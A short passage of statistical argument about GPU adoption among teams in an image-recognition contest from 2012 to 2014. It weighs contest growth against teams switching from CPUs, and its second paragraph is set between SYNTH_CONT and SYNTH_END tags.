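Another objection is that the contest grew from seven teams in 2012 to 36 in 2014, so the share of GPU users could rise without any team switching. Six of the seven teams in 2012 did not use GPUs. If those six had returned every year and kept using CPUs, and every other team had used GPUs, the share would still have reached 75% in 2013 (18 of 24 teams) and 83% in 2014 (30 of 36).

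Following only the original seven teams gives a lower figure than Nvidia's. By 2014, Toronto and the three teams that came back with convolutional networks, presumably trained on GPUs, made up four of the seven, or 57%. The contest doesn't show whether the other three switched. In a field that has stopped growing, the share using GPUs can rise only when existing users give up programs that already work.
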